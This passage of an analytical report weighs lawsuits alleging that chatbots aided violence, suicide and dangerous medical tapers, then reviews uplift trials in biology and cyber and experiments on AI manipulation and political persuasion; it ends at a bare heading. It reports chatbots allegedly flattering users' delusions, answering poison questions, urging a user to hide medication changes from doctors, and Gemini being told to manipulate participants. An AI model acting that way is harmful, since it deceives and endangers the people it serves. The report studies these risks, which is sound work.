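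Much less is public about the February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, which killed eight people, including children, and injured dozens. Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) reports that the alleged shooter had used ChatGPT regularly. OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and closed it, but did not alert the police. According to a lawsuit, the alleged shooter then opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT.

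The flag is evidence of what the user was talking about, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT replied, so neither question has an answer yet. If ChatGPT refused every time, the complaint against OpenAI would be that it knew of a danger and did too little. That complaint concerns safeguards and the company's duty to act, not uplift or influence. People who treat every such case as proof that chatbots cause violence are confusing a failure to prevent an attack with a contribution to it.

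### The Raine and Gates lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege, in Collins and colleagues' summary, that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life. The word "coached" covers both channels, because a coach teaches a person how to do something and encourages them to continue.

Clinical theory separates the two channels. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* bases its suicide scenarios on the psychologists Klonsky and May's Three-Step Theory. In the first step, pain and hopelessness together produce a desire to die. In the second, the desire intensifies if the pain outweighs the person's connection to others. The person becomes capable of an attempt only in the third. A chatbot could contribute at any of these steps, by deepening hopelessness, by taking the place of people who would have kept a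 teenager connected, or by giving practical help. The parents' allegation clearly includes practical help. To judge whether the chatbot also contributed in the other two ways, a court would need the full conversations and substantial evidence about their son's life offline.

The North Carolina suit connects the two channels most closely. James Gates sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife, Cheryl, plan to kill him. In his account, reported in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, she used the chatbot for work and household matters, then began asking about her marriage, and it acted as an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and planning to leave her with nothing. Later she asked about a poison, saying she wanted to protect herself in case he used it on her, and the suit says ChatGPT answered her questions. When she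 asked whether an autopsy would detect it, the chatbot allegedly told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason." Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes the alleged result as a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

None of this has gone to trial. Gates fell violently ill from an unknown cause and survived. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement, but that is not an admission that its chatbot caused anything. This suit would best illustrate a mixture of the two channels, but nobody has established that a crime took place.

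If the allegations are true, however, this case shows that sycophancy can cause uplift, which the simpler cases don't. A model that refuses to discuss poisons with a would-be murderer may discuss them with a frightened wife. By agreeing that the user's husband was dangerous, ChatGPT would have helped build the story that made her later questions look innocent. Accepting her version of events would have both strengthened her motive and made the model less likely to refuse.

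Capability uplift could also influence behavior. A person who is angry but afraid of prison might drop the idea, and a plan that seems likely to escape detection removes a reason to drop it. The first question, whether she would have tried, would then depend partly on the answer to the second.

### Wrong advice as a third kind of harm

Some harm occurs without anyone intending it. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off her seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death.

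The two questions don't fit this case well because they concern attempts to do harm, whereas someone changing her medication is trying to manage her health. Uplift is also the wrong word for a plan that looks like expert help but leaves the user worse off. Behavioral influence, defined broadly, does include giving someone a false belief that a taper is safe. But the problem is the content of the advice, and a blunt, unflattering chatbot could make the same mistake.

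A rough formula for this third kind of harm would be:

Expected harm = people who ask × probability that they follow the advice unchecked × probability that it is dangerously wrong × loss per case

Greater capability usually makes harm from bad advice rarer per answer, the opposite of its effect with weapons knowledge, but that gain can disappear if trust grows faster than accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model for advice, 2% of its answers are dangerous, and 10% of people follow the answers without checking. Then 2,000 people act on dangerous advice. If a better model halves the error rate to 1%, but people trust it so much more that 30% don't check, the total rises to 3,000.

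Even here the categories mix. Wan's parents also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If so, it influenced her to keep the changes from the people most likely to catch the error. In another suit, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often couched in spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In both cases the error would have caused the harm, but the surrounding language may have made the error easier to trust.

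When a chatbot gives wrong advice, we can usefully compare it with a correct answer. We would ask whether the person would have been safe if the chatbot had got the medicine right or had told them to call a doctor. That question has little to do with the ones we would ask about a gunman.

### Why logs and complaints can't establish cause

A legal complaint is one side's account. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the company holds the rest. Adams' estate says that OpenAI refused to hand over Soelberg's complete chat history, so the public record is what Soelberg chose to film and what the estate chose to cite. OpenAI's statements about other cases are also selective.

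Several complaints may also come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 shared counsel, and that large passages of their complaints were identical. Jay Edelson, the lawyer who leads the case for Adams' estate, also represents Adam Raine's parents. Shared lawyers don't make the claims false, but the eight states' complaints should not be counted as independent findings.

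A full log would show what the chatbot said, but not what would have happened without it. Chail's case shows how misleading a log can be by itself. His purchase records and job applications show that he had his plan before he joined Replika. To someone who had only the messages, it would seem that the app had made him an assassin, because they would see a lonely teenager join, call himself an assassin three days later, receive encouragement and set off for Windsor before the end of the month. The log would also omit the chatbot's part in stopping him, which came out in a police interview.

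Asking the person doesn't solve the problem. On the night of the attack, Chail wrote that he didn't think much could have stopped him. In 2023 he told a psychiatrist that he probably wouldn't have gone ahead if he had got the police job he applied for. He had also credited his surrender to Sarai's words. These statements could all be sincere, but they don't give a consistent account of what would have changed his mind.

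Chatbots are also so common that many offenders will have used one by coincidence. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* cites a survey in which 52% of American adults had used an AI chatbot. If chatbots had no effect on violence, and violent people were as likely as everyone else to use them, about half of violent offenders would still have used one. Some would have typed their plans into it, as earlier offenders did with search engines or diaries.

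That paper's collection of 18 cases can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause harm. The paper picks three cases for each of six bad outcomes, on the basis that AI had contributed, and uses GPT-5 to label the chatbot behavior responsible. This is a reasonable way to write test scenarios, which was the purpose, but it takes the causal link for granted and leaves out everyone whom a chatbot talked out of doing something harmful. Chail's change of heart, for example, is on record only because he had already climbed into the castle grounds with a crossbow.

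Better evidence on a single case would include dated signs of intention from outside the chat, such as purchases, searches and messages to friends. It would also include a check of what answers the same questions would have produced elsewhere. Investigators had dated signs of intention for Chail, so his case supports firmer answers than the others.

### Sorting contributions instead of cases

The distinction is still meaningful in mixed cases. The chatbot could be made to challenge false beliefs without changing its factual answers, or, separately, to refuse dangerous questions without changing its flattery.

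The first change might have saved Suzanne Adams, while the second would probably have made no difference, since her son needed no information. In Las Vegas, the first change would have been irrelevant, and the second might have slowed Livelsberger down, though probably not by much if a search engine had the same answers. In the North Carolina case, if the husband's account is right, either change might have prevented the plan. Uplift and influence are therefore not the same thing, because the two changes would have had different effects in some of these cases.

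The North Carolina case does rule out dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100%. If removing either contribution would have prevented the harm, each was fully necessary. This is the same interaction as in the simple model of expected harm, but in a single conversation instead of a population.

So the critics are right about labels for whole cases. If an incident database had one box for "misuse" and another for "emotional harm", Cheryl Gates' alleged conversations would be misfiled in either, and Bowen Wan's would need a third. Recording each contribution separately, and allowing "unknown" as an answer, would avoid that problem.

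They also make a good practical point about companies that divide the work between teams. Suppose one team looks for dangerous questions and another looks for distressed users. The first sees a woman asking about a poison she fears her husband might use, and lets it pass. The second sees an unhappy marriage and no sign of suicide, and lets that pass too. Only someone reading the whole conversation would notice that the woman asking about the poison has come to see her husband as an enemy.

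## What trials of capability uplift measure and have found

One argument for keeping influence out of severe-risk frameworks is that uplift is easier to measure, and OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a risk. Randomized trials are a good way to measure uplift, but their estimates so far are imprecise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Its main result is compatible both with AI cutting novices' chance of success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

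### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms. One arm can use an AI model along with ordinary tools such as search engines, while the control arm has only the ordinary tools. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the people who score the results don't know who had the model. Random assignment should make talent and effort about equal in the two arms, so if the difference in their scores is too large to be luck, the model probably caused it.

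Researchers estimate uplift as the gap in success, speed or quality between people with access to the model and people without it. They can express the gap as a difference or as U, the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. Either figure is an average over everyone who had access, including people who hardly used the model, so an unusually skilled user might gain much more.

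Trials measure uplift against a control arm that uses ordinary tools, so researchers have to decide which tools count as ordinary. Search engines now show AI-written answers, which Hong and colleagues blocked for their control arm. Allowing these answers would probably have made the measured uplift smaller, although the models would have been just as capable.

Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so they attempt a safe task that needs similar skills, such as laboratory work with harmless materials or a written plan that experts grade. Written tasks cost much less, but someone with no laboratory experience may still fail to carry out a good plan.

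Researchers often run these trials on a version of the model without its usual safeguards. With the safeguards in place, a poor result could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Someone who steals the model or tricks it into answering would also not face those refusals. Results without safeguards are closer to an upper limit on uplift than to an estimate of what the public product adds. To estimate the product's effect, a developer also needs to know how often its safeguards fail.

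### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them received four hours of training in how to use AI models. They were then randomly assigned to two arms: 77 had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 had only the internet. The staff set goals but gave no technical instruction, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

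The five tasks together modeled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Success, AI arm | Success, internet arm | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
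| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The interval beside each ratio is roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. On the main outcome, four people in the AI arm succeeded and five in the internet arm. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have done better than the internet arm.

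The work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI fails to help novices, though it is evidence against very large effects.

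The secondary outcomes suggest more benefit from AI. People in the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the one in the table because it excludes people who dropped out, and having AI may have affected who stayed.

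Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is a reasonable best guess but not a confirmed finding.

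Records of participants' activity help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they didn't request the right ones any sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants varied widely in how much they used the models, but heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells.

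### Why written tests show more uplift

Early uplift studies tested people's written answers. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course answered research questions about each stage of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Specialists graded the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

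| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 were no faster. Only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could be due to that version rather than to their knowledge helping them get more out of the model. OpenAI also pointed out that models tend to write long answers, which may score well for completeness just because they mention more.

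OpenAI called the result a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive, and noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Later that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would work with OpenAI to test how models could help non-experts, since the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes gains in knowledge from gains in what people can physically do. It reports a pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, but the sample was too small for a significant result.

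Written tests of newer models show far more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four sets with expert scores available, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

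The models alone often did better than the people using them. A novice could therefore have scored well on many of the problems by copying the model's answer, which isn't possible when the task is to keep cells alive. This difference probably explains much of the gap between a U of about 4 on a screen and an estimate near 1.4 in the laboratory. The two studies also used different people, problems and measures, so dividing one ratio by the other would not show how much uplift is lost in laboratory work.

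In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, even though the models had safeguards. Although self-reported, this figure suggests that removing safeguards may change the results of some written tests less than one would expect.

### How Anthropic turns results into a threshold decision

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed recent results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, including help to teams that have their own experts.

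For each test, the company names a result that it would consider notable. In April 2026, Anthropic reported these results for Claude Mythos Preview, using a version without safeguards:

| Test | Notable result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs write a laboratory protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of a possible 18 | 4.3 errors on average |
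| More than a dozen experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | A median of 2 or more for CB-1; for CB-2, a 4 from at least a third of experts and no fewer than three | Median of 2, with no 4s |
| Ten biologists with PhDs plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | One plan that graders find both credible and substantially improved by the model, beyond what earlier models achieved | No such plan |

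The protocol test was a randomized-style comparison, but its control group, which had only the internet, was only six people. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. They also made fewer critical errors than the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6 such errors. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and any critical error would have made the procedure fail.

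Fewer errors may therefore not lead to more success, at least for a while. If each of the 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent of the others, which is roughly how we can model them, about 0.03% of protocols would have no errors when the average was 6.6. That share would rise to 0.7% at an average of 4.3 errors and 15% at 1.8. A model could improve for several generations with hardly any effect on success, and then another improvement of similar size could have a large effect. This is a good reason to track errors as well as successes, since counting only flawless protocols would have given every arm of the trial a score of zero.

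Anthropic also had the model write protocols by itself, in five runs with extra software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as those written by the biologists who worked with the model. As in Zhang's study, the people seem to have added little to what the model could produce alone.

No test result automatically determines Anthropic's decision. It applied its CB-1 safeguards to Mythos Preview even though the protocol test, which concerns known weapons, fell well short of the notable result. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 because experts found it weak at judging which new ideas would work. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of "significant help", this model and many others already meet the CB-2 definition, since they make such teams more productive. It therefore interprets the threshold as a major step-change, such as constant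 access to a world-leading expert, and has said it will probably revise the wording. That interpretation is sensible, but the decision then depends on judging the size of an effect that no trial has measured.

The judgment has become harder since April. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision for Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than before, and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That closely resembles the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic said the model had not crossed. The decision still affected Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, which *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

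In September, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 using expert ratings, a team exercise and automated tests. It described no internet-only comparison group for the human tests. The biology experts again gave a median rating of 2. Two of three chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. In the team exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell teams with plant-disease experts from teams of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise.

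Seven of the nine participants thought the exercise would have been impossible without the model. Participants' impressions can't replace a comparison with a control arm. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over the summer that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes how much the determination depends on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks.

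Anthropic reached the same CB-2 decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organizations can apply for Mythos.

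### Cyber tests usually leave out the person

In cybersecurity, developers mostly measure what a model does by itself. For example, Anthropic's June card reports that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. These tests have no control group attempting the same work with ordinary tools.

Testing the model alone makes more sense for cyberattacks than for biology. The work happens on a computer, so a model can do it from start to finish, and testers can build a safe target and check automatically whether the attack succeeded. A real attacker can also hand most of the work to a model, like the intruder who automated 80–90% of the effort.

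But the score measures capability, and uplift depends on who is using the model. Suppose a model breaks into 60 of 100 test systems. A novice who could have broken into two alone can now break into 30 times as many. A professional who could already break into 55 gains little, unless the model also saves time or finds different weaknesses. The score can also understate the danger, because a person may contribute stolen passwords or knowledge of the target that the model lacks.

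Few companies have published cyber trials with people. In their review of public uplift evaluations, Vaccaro and colleagues list one, in which 62 volunteers at Meta attempted a hacking challenge both with and without AI. Their performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and Meta did not publish enough data to calculate U.

### Small samples, old models and borrowed motives

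Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most uplift studies are too small, lack proper comparisons or use methods too different to combine. Of the nine evaluations they list, four don't give a sample size and only OpenAI's 2024 study made its data public. Results can vary even within one company. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported a significant U of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but when it later tested that model on the same kind of task, U was 1.5 and not significant.

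They also criticize red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. It usually ends once the harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a person could have used the text or found the same information with a search engine. They recommend at least three arms: people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The AI-alone arm shows whether the person contributed anything, and the results from Zhang and Anthropic suggest it should be standard.

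Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, for example a U of 5. Researchers usually worry most about reporting an effect that isn't real, but in this field missing a real one could lead to deaths. When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues advise testing whether the data rule out a dangerous effect instead of just reporting no difference.

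By that standard, Hong and colleagues' trial is more informative than its main result suggests. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, rules out a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks but not a doubling. The trial is therefore reassuring only to someone who thinks a doubling would be tolerable.

Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and Anthropic alone has released several stronger generations since. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheap to collect:

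U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

Each β is a weight that researchers would estimate from earlier trials, but nine evaluations of different tasks, several with no published result, are far too few for that. The laboratory trial also shows that benchmarks can mislead, because its models had excellent scores on biology tests but gave novices only modest help.

Uplift on a stand-in task may not predict uplift on the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the knowledge, equipment and time they need, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. That check can't include the real task, because a trial of it would be unethical. One of their suggested standards, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the stand-in and on the target, is also low, since it would explain only about 6% of the variation. Hong and colleagues'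 tasks also leave out much of the real task, because participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one project.

Another limit is that the participants have no wish to harm anyone. An attacker might work for a year, whereas Hong and colleagues' volunteers could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Greater determination wouldn't necessarily raise U, because a determined person also learns more from textbooks and videos.

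The more serious consequence for the comparison with influence is that everyone in a trial has agreed to attempt the task. In the simple model of expected harm, this sets the probability of an attempt to 1 in both arms. If a model made some users want to attack people, or talked others out of it, the trial's results would show neither effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more people with AI started tasks, and the models may have encouraged them as well as informed them. But the volunteers were paid by the hour for harmless work, so even knowing whether the models encouraged them would reveal little about anyone's willingness to do harm. Measuring that willingness requires separate tests of how models behave and how they affect people.

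### Evidence that would settle the size of uplift

The most useful next step would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. The number of participants it needs depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If 6.6% of the control arm succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers need roughly 530 people per arm for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. They would need only about 70 per arm with tasks that 30% of the control arm can finish. Researchers could move the success rate closer to 30% by giving people more time or by recruiting people with some laboratory training. Recruiting trained people would also fill a gap, because the physical trials have tested novices and Anthropic has tested experts mainly on written work.

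Such a trial should include an arm in which the AI does the written parts alone, and should record intermediate steps as well as final success. A smaller trial would have to repeat the same tasks whenever models improved substantially, with a new control arm each time, since people and search engines change too. After several rounds, researchers could check whether benchmark scores predict results in the laboratory. For cybersecurity, researchers would need to give novices and professionals the same test systems, with and without a model, and measure how many systems each group breaks into and how long it takes.

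Developers would also have to decide in advance how much uplift is too much. A company that had set its limit at 2 could conclude from an interval of 1.2 to 1.8 that the uplift was acceptable. Without a limit, readers could describe the same result as either a modest gain or an 80% increase in the number of people able to make a weapon.

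## What experiments on AI influence measure and have found

Researchers can measure some aspects of AI influence, even though OpenAI's framework leaves it out. They can count how often a model uses manipulative tactics and test whether a ten-minute conversation changes what people say they believe. Their samples are usually far larger than those of uplift trials. But they can't measure most of the harms that would justify delaying a release, such as a worsening delusion, because causing them would be unethical.

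### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants read flip cards that favored one option. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal to win them over to one option. The researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics on half of these people. For the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

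In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate from their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and participants were debriefed at the end.

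The percentages below come from the studies' published counts. "Changed sides" applies to people who initially disagreed with the cards or the chatbot. "Strengthened view" applies to everyone else and means they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Gemini with only a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
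| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
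| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini changed opinions much more than actions. On policy, it raised the share of people who changed sides by at least 14 percentage points, but it raised donations by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. It had no significant effect on either action in the health studies, and when it was given only a goal, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views.

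Some of the variation between topics probably comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and 58% of people who read them strengthened their view. For the finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions, the figure was 17%, so Gemini had much more room to outperform them. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

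Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions they were offered, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model's test results in one country hold elsewhere, or that changes in opinion predict what people will do.

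### More manipulative tactics, similar results

An AI judge measured propensity by checking every reply in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal.

In policy, more than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made no significant difference to any outcome. In finance, the instruction to manipulate helped Gemini strengthen people's views but didn't significantly change anything else. The instruction had more effect in health, where it made people more likely to change sides.

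One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. But the researchers didn't assign tactics at random. If Gemini used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, guilt would look counterproductive even if it had no effect.

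The counts are also approximate, because the AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure.

Most people use chatbots that have no hidden goal, but no participant talked to a version of Gemini like that. The closest substitute was a set of simulated conversations in which Gemini only had to help a user, played by an AI, reach a decision. In these conversations, 1.9% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 32% chance of containing at least one manipulative reply, if replies were independent. However, 1.9% may be too high for real users, because in the other two conditions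 Gemini used at least twice as much manipulation with simulated users as with real people.

The eight tactics don't include flattery or agreement. If a chatbot told the man in the earlier example that his brother was untrustworthy, the judge might detect it, because that casts doubt on someone around him. But a chatbot that only praised his perceptiveness and said his fears made sense could get a nearly perfect score.

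### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues use the rate of manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's ability to reason. They use changes in belief and behavior as a proxy for outcome harm. A bad outcome can occur without process harm. If a chatbot makes an honest case for a fund that later collapses, someone who invested on its advice loses money but has not been manipulated.

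The proxy for outcomes is the weaker of the two. Choosing a risky fund isn't harmful in itself, and people may have chosen it because Gemini made a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" and don't claim that manipulation caused all of it.

These studies give little reason to expect process harm to predict outcome harm. Such a link would help developers, because they can count manipulative tactics before release without recruiting participants. A developer that wants to limit manipulation for its own sake can set a maximum rate of manipulative replies. To apply a capability threshold like Google DeepMind's, which depends on a model's ability to change beliefs and behavior, it also needs experiments with people.

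### Political persuasion depends heavily on facts

The largest experiments on AI influence are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade more than 76,000 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position, or 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

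Several changes made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion-scoring model (open models) | 2.32 |
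| Personalizing the argument | 0.43 |

The researchers built the scoring model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, but added much less to the most advanced models. Still, a developer that tests only the version it plans to release may underestimate what a propagandist could achieve with some extra engineering.

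The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. At that rate, 15 extra claims would add 4.5 points, but the claims may not have caused all of that increase, because the rate is a correlation across different instructions.

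Experiments during three election campaigns give better evidence of cause, because the researchers stopped some chatbots from using facts. Chatbots that could use facts moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that stopping chatbots from using facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

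The effects were smaller in the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him according to Waldron, or 2.3 points according to Science in Poland. These are changes in how people rated the candidates, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched sides. Even so, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

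These counts include false claims as well as true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims across all models as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told the model to rely on information. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

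It is therefore unclear how much of this persuasion was manipulation. A long list of accurate, relevant facts is honest argument, but a chatbot can also mislead by choosing which facts to leave out. A limit based only on persuasiveness would restrict both honest and misleading chatbots, including any that talk people out of conspiracy theories, which Waldron reports that AI arguments can do.

### Personalization, persistence and real campaigns

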